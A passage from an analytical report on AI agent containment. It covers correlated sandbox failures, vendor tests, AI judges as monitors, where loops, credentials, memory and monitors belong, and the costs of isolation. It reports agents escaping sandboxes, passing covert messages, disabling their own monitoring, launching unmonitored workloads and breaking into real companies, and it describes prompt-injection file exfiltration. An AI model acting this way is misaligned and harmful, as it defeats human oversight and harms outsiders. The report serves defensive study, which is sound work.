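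One administrator's mistake can also remove several protections. At Irregular, one misunderstanding left the network open and made Claude's instructions false. Both safeguards depended on the same belief about how the machines were set up. Such a mistake can also affect several companies. Sibenco notes in a commentary on the incidents that cases at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all arose in Irregular's test environment.

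Finally, even barriers that share no components may fail together, because they face the same agent. In an August 2026 test by Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, which Schneier relayed, a model escaped a standard virtual machine. A model that can do this is likely to be better than most at getting past other barriers too.

Differences in capability between agents can be enough to make barriers fail together, even if the barriers fail independently for any given agent. Suppose half of a company's runs use a weak agent that gets past each barrier 1% of the time, and half use a strong one that gets past each barrier 9% of the time. Each barrier fails in 5% of all runs, so an operator who multiplies the average failure rates would expect both to fail in 0.25% of runs. Both actually fail in 0.41% of runs, and almost all of those involve the strong agent. The operator will therefore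 underestimate the risk from its strongest agent.

### Red Hat's three configurations

In July 2026 Red Hat, which sells Linux-based business software, ran the same coding agent behind three sets of protections. The first was a lightweight virtual machine with no network filter. The second was OpenShell, a sandbox from the chip company NVIDIA that limits file access, system calls and outbound network traffic, running in an ordinary container. The third put OpenShell inside the virtual machine. Red Hat tried two attacks on each, sending secrets to an outside server and exploiting a known flaw in the Linux kernel.

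| Protection | Attempt to send out secrets | Attack on the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine only | Secrets leaked | Contained |
| OpenShell only | Blocked | Damage reached another container |
| Both | Blocked | Contained |

The kernel attack is an example of a common-cause failure. All of OpenShell's protections were on, but none stopped it because they all depend on the kernel working properly. Red Hat adds that OpenShell's own software shares that kernel, so an attacker could alter the filter itself. The flaw had been in Linux for nine years before anyone found it.

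Red Hat's companion article describes the combined design as "complementary layers covering each other's blind spots". That's a good reason to use both products, but the protection differs from that in the 5% × 5% calculation because each attack could be stopped by only one of them. If OpenShell's filter had failed, the virtual machine would have let the secrets out, as it did in the first configuration.

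When each barrier stops a different attack, the failure rates come closer to adding than multiplying. If each barrier fails 5% of the time against its attack, an agent that can try both attacks has a 9.75% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.95²). That's far better than using either barrier alone, since one of the attacks would then always succeed, but it's well above the 0.25% that multiplying the rates would give. To get the lower figure, an operator needs two barriers that can each stop the same attack.

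The test doesn't measure how often either product fails. Red Hat ran the attacks directly, without testing whether a model would carry them out, and chose each one to hit a gap it already knew about in one of the products. It also sells the virtual-machine product, so it had a commercial interest in showing that OpenShell needed a virtual machine. Still, the result should be useful to anyone who had thought of OpenShell's many restrictions as separate layers.

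### TNG's four sandboxes

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* (September 2026) compares four sandboxes against six types of attack and finds that none of them blocked every attack. TNG built a fake app containing passwords and user data, put more fake secrets outside the project folder, and told agents running Claude models to escape. The attacks were reading a protected file, reading and writing outside the project, connecting to the internet, sending data out and running dangerous commands. TNG turned off approval prompts to test only the sandboxes' own enforcement.

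In TNG's test, Claude Code's built-in sandbox protected files well against unwanted changes but didn't restrict reading or network access, and the agent sent out all the fake passwords. Anthropic says this sandbox denies network access by default, so the mode TNG used may explain the difference. Nono, an open-source sandbox, couldn't protect an individual file inside an allowed folder on Linux and needed careful configuration to restrict network access.

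The other two were TNG's own. One, OMAC, blocked access to the protected file and to anything outside the project, and sent network traffic through a proxy. Users normally build up its rules by answering prompts, so its protection depends partly on how carefully they answer. The second used a container with a filtered network. An agent with full control inside the container deleted the files there but did not harm the host. That counts as a miss on TNG's test, though a user who could start a new container might not mind much.

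TNG's test is a poor basis for ranking the four products because TNG compared two of its own with two rivals and mostly gives short descriptions, without a score for each attack.

Claude Code's sandbox, Nono and OMAC all rely on restrictions built into the operating system, and according to TNG, all three use Apple's Seatbelt. Running one inside another on a Mac might block actions that one sandbox's rules would allow, but a flaw in Seatbelt could defeat both.

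### Guards that are themselves AI models

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often safeguards miss the same actions. The safeguards were a set of fixed rules and several AI judges, which are models that read a proposed action and decide whether to allow it. Yang gave them 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which they should have blocked.

The rules missed 13.4% of those 560 and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 1.4%, and the actual figure was 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. Under the beta-factor formula, this implies a common-cause share of about 46%, more than twice the 20% in the earlier example.

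When Yang counted passing an action to a human as a miss, four judges gave about as much protection as 1.65 independent ones. Using judges from different companies helped little. Some of the overlap in their misses may come from actions that are hard for any judge to assess, but Yang couldn't separate this effect from weaknesses the judges share.

The results also don't prove that rules and judges fail independently, since Yang detected no link but had too little data to rule one out. Nobody was adapting attacks to the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar set, mostly about cloud systems, and with a miss rate that high they wouldn't help much even if they failed independently.

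*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a stronger link between the failures of two copies of one model. In a preregistered experiment with 18,000 missions, one agent handed work to another. When the two were copies of the same model, they failed together on 36.3% of missions, against 14.6% if their failures had been independent. In 90% of the missions where at least one failed, both did. Some link is to be expected when one agent works from another's output, but using a different model for the second agent weakened it. Using a model from a different company didn't weaken it further.

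These failures were at ordinary tasks, so the figures don't apply directly to containment. They still give an operator a reason not to use an agent's own model as its only monitor, and to pair any AI monitor with a fixed rule.

Separately written software can share faults too. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had people independently write 27 versions of one program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. The repeat also found substantial common failures. A company that asks two coding agents to each write a network filter shouldn't assume it has two independent barriers.

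### Does an air gap escape the problem?

An air gap removes some common causes of failure. With no outside connection, a flaw in a package service, an incomplete filter or a careless allowlist entry can't give agents internet access. An air gap also tends to fail for different reasons from a software barrier, because a kernel flaw can't create a physical connection. That makes it a good candidate for the independent third barrier in the table.

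An air gap does not remove the causes of failure inside the building. OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages in the package service two weeks before any of them used it to reach the internet, and an air gap would not have stopped those messages. It might not have stopped agents from taking over an internal research cluster in July either. Machines behind the gap can still share a kernel, a login system and a set of administrators, and a bad software update that staff carry in can reach all of them.

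An air gap is also a single barrier if the operator has nothing else. With the illustrative figures, an air gap that failed in 1.16% of runs would be no better than two barriers that each fail in 5% of runs and share a common cause of failure. To beat two independent barriers, it would have to fail in fewer than 0.25% of runs. A well-run air gap may do much better than that, but Irregular's machines show that people can believe a system is offline when it isn't.

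Adding an air gap to the other barriers makes more sense than replacing them with it. Suppose the gap fails in 1% of runs and the two barriers inside it fail together in 1.16%. If the gap fails independently of the other two, an agent gets through all three in about 0.012% of runs. But if a fifth of the gap's failures come from an administrator's mistake that also disables the inner barriers, the agent gets through in about 0.21% of runs, 18 times as often. Giving different people control of the gap and the inner barriers would make such a mistake less likely.

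An operator can look for these links by assuming that one barrier has failed and testing whether the next one holds, as OpenAI did in tests it reported in October. Testing each barrier separately would miss a fault that appears only after another barrier has failed.

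## Which components belong inside the boundary

Any component can create risk on either side of the boundary. "Inside" means within the agent's reach, which isn't always the same as on the same machine. An agent that takes over its sandbox also gets everything else in it. Keeping the sandbox nearly empty limits what the agent can get, but it still needs passwords, packages and tools from somewhere. A component outside the sandbox usually has more access than the agent does, so it can become a way out if it takes requests from the agent.

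### The agent's code and the agent loop

The code an agent writes belongs inside the boundary. Outside, it would run with the full access of whoever launched the agent, usually before anyone had read it. The remaining danger is in the files the code leaves behind. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* advises operators to stop agents from changing any configuration file, even in their own project folder, because programs outside the sandbox often read such files and act on them. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* tells developers to review an agent's output before moving it out. Agents that only answer questions or call outside services don't need to run code, and OpenAI's *Architecture* includes a set-up with no sandbox for them.

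The agent loop is the part of the harness that calls the model and passes its commands to the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the problems the company had when it put the loop, the agent's code and the session record in a single container. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it froze, engineers couldn't tell whether the fault was in the loop, the network or the container, and they couldn't easily look inside because it often held customers' data. Every session also had to wait for a container to start, even if it never ran a command. After Anthropic moved the loop out of the container, the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

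An agent loop that runs outside the sandbox may be able to exempt commands from its restrictions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the restrictions on each command. Anthropic warns that a planted instruction or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

The usual advice is still to put the loop outside the boundary. OpenAI accepts running it inside as convenient for prototypes, but recommends keeping the loop on trusted machines, along with approvals, audit logs and recovery. Australia's cyber security agency also wants controls in the harness, according to iTnews. Those controls offer little protection if the agent can rewrite them. An operator can avoid most of Claude Code's problem by not letting the loop waive the sandbox's rules.

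### How Claude Cowork's loop moved

Claude Cowork originally ran everything, including the agent loop, inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, so no outside process could grant the agent an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why.

Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the computer itself and left code execution in the virtual machine. According to its *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, if the virtual machine fails, Claude can still use its file and web tools, but shell commands report that the workspace is unavailable.

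Anthropic says moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on the code. That's true of the code, but the loop also reads and writes files in the user's connected folders and fetches web pages. A permission system in the application limits those actions, and a bug there could expose files that were inaccessible from the original virtual machine.

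This was probably a reasonable trade-off, since a fixed file-reading tool is much more predictable than code a model has just written. Still, NVIDIA warns about using the operating system to restrict only shell commands and leaving the application to control everything else. Whether the impact was minimal depends on how good Cowork's permission system is.

Cowork changed again in July 2026, when sessions began running on Anthropic's servers by default, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* shows the loop and the code together again, as in the first design, in a temporary sandbox that Anthropic destroys when the session ends. However, the network filter and the tokens for customers' other services are now outside the sandbox. Where the loop runs matters less if its sandbox holds little of value and the loop can't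 change the network rules.

### Credentials

When Anthropic kept credentials in the same container as the agent's code, an attacker could steal the tokens just by getting Claude to read its own environment, then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic could have issued tokens with fewer permissions, but it points out that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with them, and Claude keeps improving.

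So Anthropic moved the tokens for outside tools to a vault. When Claude calls such a tool, a proxy fetches the right token and makes the call, so neither Claude nor the loop sees the token. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* recommends a similar separation, on the assumption that attackers will try to plant instructions and steal data. The security company CrowdStrike does the same for agents that practise hacking. Its *Secure Agent Harness Execution* adds that the company's test environments contain no live secrets, only test credentials or decoys that staff can revoke immediately.

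An agent can still misuse a credential it can't read. If the proxy forwards any request to the company's payment system, the billing agent can make payments without seeing the password. The proxy therefore needs to limit what each agent may request. NVIDIA recommends starting with few or no credentials and adding only what the current task requires.

### Package services and approved addresses

A package service inside the boundary with no outside connection will eventually lack something an agent needs. One that fetches packages on request gives the agent an indirect internet connection, which OpenAI's agents exploited in July. The usual compromise is a store of packages inside the boundary that staff fill from outside. Agents should be able to read from the store but not write to it, because they could use write access to leave one another messages.

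Someone still has to handle requests for missing packages. CrowdStrike pauses an agent that tries to install a system package and refuses the request if no operator answers in time. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It also recommends human approval where errors would have serious consequences, such as network egress, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Given how readily Claude Code's users approved requests, human approval will work only if the requests are rare.

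Adding a service to an allowlist gives the agent access to every function at that address unless something else limits its requests. If a company lets its billing agent contact a code-hosting site to download packages, the agent may also be able to publish files there or write to strangers.

Cowork had this problem from the start. Two days after its release, the security company PromptArmor reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that files could leak through Anthropic's own address. Willison (2026) linked to the report on 14 January under the same title.

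PromptArmor says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude.ai, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 also leaked files in a separate test.

Anthropic later added a proxy that checks each request to that address for the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks an option that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

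Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because a request's origin can be identified only there. To Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. But this puts the proxy on the same side of the boundary as the agent. Pluto Security's *Claude Cowork Security* found a strong boundary around the virtual machine and a deliberately permissive interior, where the program managing the agent has full administrator rights. An agent that took over the virtual machine might therefore be able to interfere with the proxy. In cloud sessions, by contrast, all outgoing traffic passes through a filter outside the sandbox, and Anthropic says the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass it.

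### External tools

Many agents reach outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The program that offers a tool is called an MCP server, even when it runs on the user's laptop. Cowork originally ran these local servers in its virtual machine. Anthropic found that this made them harder to audit and that updates to the virtual machine could break them. Some couldn't run there because they had to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases.

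Anthropic moved the local servers outside the boundary. It now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow. NVIDIA instead recommends sandboxing tool servers, their start-up scripts and everything else the agent can trigger. It reasons that an application can inspect a command before it starts but loses control once the command launches another program, while the operating system can restrict both.

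NVIDIA's advice seems better as a default. A tool that queries a local database needs a connection to that database, but not access to the rest of the computer. Anthropic's arrangement is easier to run and works with more tools, but it gives a faulty or malicious tool much of the user's own access.

Cowork's browser has a similar weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* notes that the agent browses in the user's own Chrome, which runs outside the virtual machine and is already logged in to the user's accounts. An attacker could therefore use a malicious web page to try to direct an agent that has access to those accounts.

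A tool on someone else's server can't go inside the boundary, and its owner can change it after the user has approved it. Anthropic suggests trying unfamiliar tools on fake data first. Even a trustworthy tool can return text that an attacker wrote, so Anthropic also recommends inspecting results before the model reads them. CrowdStrike checks outgoing requests, allowing only named operations and limiting where requests can go and how much data they can carry.

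### Stored memory and model weights

An agent's memory is whatever it keeps from one session to the next, such as a user's preferences or lessons from earlier work. By default, OpenAI stores this memory in the sandbox, where the agent can read and rewrite it. That is convenient, but if someone plants an instruction in the memory, the agent will reload it each time it starts. Destroying the sandbox doesn't remove the instruction if the operator copies the memory into the next sandbox.

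Notes kept outside the boundary go out of date if the agent can never change them. OpenAI offers a read-only mode, which makes sense for an agent that handles untrusted documents. The operator can then update the notes after checking them. Anthropic expects that products will increasingly need automatic checks on memory at the start of a session. The operator can delete other leftovers. NVIDIA suggests rebuilding long-lived sandboxes on a schedule, such as weekly, because old code and secrets pile up in them.

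Model weights are easier to place. They can stay outside the boundary because the agent's code never needs them. If they were inside, an agent could copy or damage them. The agent still needs a connection to the model, but that connection only has to carry text. Anthropic keeps the servers behind Cowork's cloud sessions separate from its research and model-training environments.

Training makes the separation harder because the results of each attempt have to reach the software that adjusts the weights. An agent that tampers with its score can therefore change the model without direct access to the weights. For this reason, the scoring software should also run outside the sandbox and treat everything it receives from the sandbox as untrusted.

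### Logs and monitors

An agent may be able to alter or delete a log kept inside its sandbox. CrowdStrike has a separate supervisor write an append-only log, with each entry chained to the earlier ones so that tampering is evident. Anthropic keeps its managed agents' session records outside the sandbox so that a new agent loop can pick up the work after a crash.

Recording from outside misses some activity, and some of what it captures looks innocent. Anthropic warns that after a malicious tool result misleads an agent, the log may show only a successful, authorised request.

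Isolation can also hide the agent from its owner, as it did when Cowork's virtual machine shut out companies' security software. Moving Cowork to the cloud didn't solve this, because the work now happens on Anthropic's computers. Cowork sessions were at first missing from Anthropic's audit logs and from its Compliance API, which lets companies collect records of employees' use. Harmonic Security reports that enterprise customers have been able to get full transcripts through the API since 26 August 2026. A transcript may explain an agent's behaviour better than security software would, but the company relies on Anthropic to supply it.

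Monitors must be able to observe the sandbox but be beyond the agent's control. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine work had weakened its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The agents could change the code that contained the monitoring software's settings, so the monitoring was in practice inside the boundary, wherever the software itself ran.

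OpenAI also found several cases in which an agent launched a new workload with monitoring turned off. According to Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, the original agent was still monitored but the workload it launched was not. OpenAI has instructed its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require every category of workload to have a safety case, which is a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, and to shut down any workload that doesn't meet this requirement.

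The planned shutdown is the stronger measure because it doesn't depend on a reviewer recognising each attempt. Better still, the system that launches workloads could attach a monitor to every one and give agents no setting to change.

### The stop control

A stop control inside the sandbox may fail if the sandbox freezes, and an agent might disable it. A stop control outside the sandbox may not reach everything the agent has started. Ending the agent loop prevents new commands, but a program already running in the sandbox could keep running. If a developer connects its own machine to OpenAI's hosted agents, OpenAI runs the loop and the developer's code has to shut down the machine, so someone needs to test that both the loop and the machine stop.

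OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers that an action may finish before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo earlier actions. Depending on how a developer's software keeps track of a conversation, OpenAI may be able to send an alert but not stop the agent automatically. The system doesn't cover requests made through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface.

The stop control therefore belongs outside the boundary, able to cut off the sandbox and its network as well as the loop. CrowdStrike also gives every run a time limit, which will end the run even if every monitor has missed a problem, though the limit itself can't detect misbehavior.

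### Different boundaries for different settings

The table gives a reasonable arrangement for each setting, assuming the agent's code is inside the boundary and the weights, logs and stop control are outside it.

| Setting | What goes inside with the code | What else stays outside | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Saved web pages and a read-only package store | Agent loop, scoring software and monitors | The scoring process, through the results it accepts; other runs, if they share a service |
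| Evaluation | Simulated targets and test credentials | Agent loop, monitors and a person who approves exceptions | Outsiders, if a connection is open by mistake; any sensitive test material |
| Internal use | A working copy of the company's code | Live credentials, monitor settings and the system that launches workloads | Every company system the agent has permission to change |
| Customer products | The user's chosen files and, in a Cowork cloud session, the agent loop | Network filter and tokens for connected services | The chosen files, the functions of approved services and any logged-in browser |

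The training arrangement would make a poor product because a customer's agent couldn't open a live calendar or send an invoice. Product settings would be dangerous in an evaluation where testers had switched off the model's safeguards, because an approved service that helps customers might give a hacking agent a way to reach people outside the test. Test credentials are fine in an evaluation, where nobody needs the result to take effect, but an internal agent can't use them to repair a live service.

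The boundary is hardest to draw when a company uses agents internally, because an agent's job may include changing the boundary itself. A company might reasonably ask an agent to update its network filter or monitoring software. The agent can draft the change in a sandbox, but someone else should review and deploy it.

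## What isolation costs in money, speed and realistic testing

Isolation has four main drawbacks: extra computing, engineering work, slower research, and training or tests that no longer resemble real use. Reviewing agents' changes, stocking package stores and copying websites all take time and money. The few figures OpenAI has given mostly concern delays and monitoring, and monitoring is a separate expense from isolation.

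### Computing power

A sandbox usually needs much less computing power than the model that uses it. Amazon's engineers built Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine system, to start a machine in about an eighth of a second and add less than five megabytes of memory use. Substitute kernels such as gVisor can slow programs down more. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long under gVisor, and that opening a file could take 216 times as long.

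gVisor's developers have improved it since then, and an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model anyway. The delay matters more for a job that opens thousands of small files, such as compiling a large program.

Testing the boundary can cost more than running it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens (the words or word pieces a model processes) to have its models attack the new defences. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, 300 billion would cost $3 million. Some agents combined several bugs to escape small virtual machines. Others signalled between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware, a covert channel much like those Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about, so it will probably have to keep paying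 for such tests.

The overhead of monitoring is clearer. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference (running a model to get output, rather than adjusting its weights) it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing.

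eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) equates the 20% with a fifth of an entire computing cluster, which is too high. Even if a cluster did nothing but monitored inference, every 100 units of agent work would need 20 units of monitoring, or a sixth of the total. The share is lower in training, where some of the computing goes into adjusting the weights. If inference took 60 of every 100 units, monitoring would add 12. OpenAI doesn't plan to pass this cost directly to customers, according to a statement to The Register that eWeek relays.

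A developer can't count the 20% as a saving from an air gap, because agents behind the gap could still attack other machines there and would still need monitoring. Isolation may let a developer get by with weaker monitoring for a while. Anthropic is doing roughly this by keeping its evaluations offline until its monitoring improves.

### Engineering work

OpenAI says its new security standards required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but its August announcement doesn't include the hours or money spent. Staff had to review paused workloads and move some of them to environments that met the new requirements, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards*.

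The work adds up even when each job is small. If a company had 2,000 training environments and an engineer needed half a day to check each one, the checks would take 1,000 working days, or between four and five years of one person's time. Researchers also keep changing the environments, so some of the checks would soon be out of date. These numbers are invented, but the OpenAI engineer whom Green quoted did describe thousands of constantly changing environments.

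Some of OpenAI's spending also paid for fixes that anyone can use, including its competitors. Constantin reports that OpenAI sent these fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor and two other open-source projects that people use to build sandboxes.

Safety documentation is another recurring cost. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards. The documentation also covers alignment and monitoring, so only part of its cost comes from isolation.

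### OpenAI's two pauses

In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold and had no announced restart date, while smaller training runs and tests went ahead. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by 23 October the company had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. It is unclear from this whether the largest run had also resumed.

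The second pause lasted 11 days, from the escape through the DNS filter on 20 September until 1 October. The two pauses total 25 days, but it's hard to turn that into money or lost progress because they covered different work and staff could presumably do something else in the meantime. According to Virtualization Review, OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of July's activity and restricted researchers' access to it. Any experiments that depended on the model had to stop or change.

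Isolation accounts for only part of the 25 days, because OpenAI used the August pause to expand its monitoring as well as to strengthen its sandboxes. OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Another reason for the pause was that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, at which the company's own rules required it to pause development. Fortune describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

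The September pause followed a failure of isolation. OpenAI would have had no reason to stop on 20 September if the DNS filter had been sound, so the 11-day pause is better seen as part of the damage that good isolation prevents. It also suggests that building a boundary properly at the start is cheaper than repairing it while expensive training is on hold.

A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its competitors. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's August pause by saying that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a bold claim, because Anthropic had reported less than a month earlier that Claude had broken into real companies. But Axios also notes that both companies were slowing some releases.

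### Moving researchers into the data centre

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in Fortune on 16 October 2026 that disconnecting data centres would mean placing research teams inside them. Adler thought the cost might be too high for one company acting alone.

A researcher can normally start an experiment from an office or from home, watch the results come in and change the settings. If no connection leaves the data centre, the researcher has to go there, and so do the engineers who repair the software and the people who respond to alarms. A company with several data centres would need a team at each one, or would have to send people to wherever the next experiment was running. Companies often build data centres where land and electricity are cheap, which may not be where their researchers want to live.

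A developer that disconnected alone could also lose ground to competitors that kept working remotely. A rule requiring every developer to disconnect would remove that disadvantage, but each would still have to pay for the offices and work more slowly.

A week after Adler's article, OpenAI announced that it had moved all its frontier reinforcement learning offline. OpenAI acted without waiting for a common rule, but it cut off only the agents and left the data centres connected, so its staff can still start and watch experiments from elsewhere. An air gap would prevent that. OpenAI's move is not a counterexample to Adler's argument, because it avoided the expense that concerned Adler.

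OpenAI's decision shows that one company will accept the cost of offline training alone. It is much weaker evidence about the cost of a full air gap. No developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model behind an air gap and published what it cost. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still described containing models in sandboxed environments during research.

A smaller air gap might be affordable. After the July intrusion, an expert named Saxe told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to air gap its test environment, but acknowledged not knowing the details of the set-up. A company could put one group of machines behind a gap for its most dangerous hacking tests and have a few staff work beside them until the tests ended. This wouldn't be cheap, because the machines would need enough specialised chips to run the model, but most of the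 company's researchers could stay where they were.

### What agents can learn from a copy of the web

OpenAI's agents now train on saved pages and practice web applications. These are good enough for a lot of work, such as learning to search, compare sources, follow links and notice when two pages disagree. Every agent sees the same pages, so researchers can compare a new model with an old one without worrying that a website changed between tests. Mistakes are also harmless, because an agent that orders 500 chairs from a practice shop hasn't placed a real order.

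| Environment | What it's good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Saved web pages | Searching, reading and checking sources | Pages nobody saved, recent news and replies to anything the agent sends |
| Simulated websites | Filling in forms, making purchases and recovering from mistakes | Faults and features that the builders didn't think of, and real people |
| Live web | Working under the conditions customers will face | Identical conditions for every test, and protection for outsiders |

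A saved page shows only what was there when somebody saved it, so it can't process an unusual date that an agent enters in a hotel's booking form. A simulated hotel can process the date, but only according to rules its builders wrote. Neither includes a hotel employee who might phone to say that the room is flooded. Developers can have another model play the employee, though that model may be more patient or predictable than a person.

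Some skills are difficult to teach offline. An agent meant to learn from customers' feedback needs contact with customers. An agent that will use another company's online service can practise with a copy, but the real service may change its rules, reject a login or stop responding. The copy needs regular maintenance to match the real service.

Offline scores can also mislead. Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested web agents on cached and live websites and found that the results differed substantially. One reason was that a task can often be completed in more than one way. The cached test recognised only the recorded route, whereas an agent on a live site could succeed by another. The models in that study are old, but a modern agent would face the same problem with any test that saved only one route.

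This error is a particular problem in tests of hacking ability. A human attacker can look up a manual or download a tool, so an agent that can do neither may seem less dangerous than it is. The developer might then choose safeguards that are too weak for the released model. Putting manuals and common tools inside the test environment would help if the testers correctly guess what an attacker would want.

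Isolated tests can also make an agent look more reliable than it would be on ordinary websites. Saved pages load every time, and a practice shop doesn't lock anyone out after three wrong passwords.

A developer can check for such gaps by running a small, closely supervised sample of tasks on the live web. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks offline and 70% live. The developer would need about 290 tasks in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical standard, which is manageable when testing ordinary skills.

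Detecting rare misbehaviour takes a very large number of test runs. Claude broke into real organisations in about one in 23,500 of the runs in Anthropic's first review. At that rate, a developer would need around 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one break-in. Running that many tests on the live web would expose outsiders to the behaviour the developer was trying to measure. An offline test can record an agent's attempts to get out without letting them succeed, so it's the better choice here, even though it can't show everything the agent would do after getting out.

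An agent that has only used fake websites might also learn to treat every website as fake. In Irregular's tests, Claude's instructions wrongly said that everything was a simulation, so the break-ins there don't show that offline training causes this problem. Still, developers should check how an agent behaves when it has good reason to think that a website belongs to someone.

### When isolation is worth the cost

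A simple rule can help a developer compare all these costs with the benefits. Isolation pays when:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the probability of serious harm without isolation, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the extra cost of isolation. The probabilities and the cost must cover the same period. C should include slower research and less realistic tests, although pricing either takes some guesswork.

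Suppose a company can isolate its hacking tests for an extra $6 million a year, and this reduces the annual chance of a serious break-in from 5% to 2%. Isolation then breaks even if a break-in would cause a loss of $200 million ($6 million ÷ 0.03). The table shows what happens if the estimated loss is ten times smaller or larger.

| Loss from a serious break-in | Expected loss avoided each year | Result after the $6 million cost |
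|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0.6 million | $5.4 million worse off |
| $200 million | $6 million | Breaks even |
| $2 billion | $60 million | $54 million better off |

The answer depends equally on how far isolation reduces the chance of a break-in. If the reduction were only one percentage point, the break-even loss would rise to $600 million.

The loss is especially hard to estimate because past incidents may be much milder than future ones. Scientific American described the disclosed damage at Hugging Face as limited. A developer who estimated L from that damage alone might undervalue isolation. If agents had quietly altered a popular model, the damage could have spread to everyone who downloaded it.

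Suppose 99 out of 100 serious break-ins would cost $20 million each and the other would cost $10 billion. The average loss is then about $120 million, and isolation at $6 million a year isn't worth it. If one break-in in 50 would cost $10 billion instead, the average rises to about $220 million and isolation is worth the money. There were too few incidents in 2026 to tell these two rates apart.

L should include losses to outsiders, even if the developer would never have to pay for them. It should also include any pause a break-in would cause, such as OpenAI's 11 days in September. A developer that counts those days under L shouldn't count them again under C.

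The rule also treats a rare disaster as equivalent to many small losses with the same expected total. That's reasonable for a company replacing stolen laptops, but less so for irreparable harm. Someone who wanted to avoid such harm could sensibly pay more than the rule allows.

Finally, the developer should apply the rule to each additional measure separately. Suppose going offline has already cut the annual risk of a $3 billion loss from 5% to 2% for $6 million, and a full air gap would cut it to 1% for another $100 million. Going offline prevents an expected $90 million in losses. The air gap prevents only $30 million more, and wouldn't break even unless the loss was at least $10 billion. It appears worthwhile only when the two measures are assessed together, because their combined benefit of $120 million exceeds their combined cost of $106 million.

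## Who accepts the remaining risk and who pays for harm

The break-even rule includes every loss, whoever suffers it, but the company deciding whether to isolate its agents may leave out losses that fall on others. Accepting a risk means going ahead while knowing, at least roughly, what could go wrong. People can also be exposed to a risk they had no part in accepting. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI connected its package service, but Hugging Face staff had to clean up after the agents that escaped through that service.

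### Making one person sign

In security practice, a named official is responsible for accepting a risk. US federal agencies follow the Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in 2018. Staff assess how much harm a system's failure could do, choose and install safeguards, and have someone check that they work. A senior manager, called the authorizing official, reads the results and a list of known weaknesses with plans for fixing them, then approves or rejects the system. Staff keep monitoring approved systems, and the official can withdraw approval if the risk grows.

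The official can delegate nearly all of this work, but not the decision or the signature. NIST reserves the role for government employees, so an agency can't hire a contractor to accept its risks. The official has to consider risks to individuals, other organisations and the country as well as to the agency, but nobody has to consult those outside the agency.

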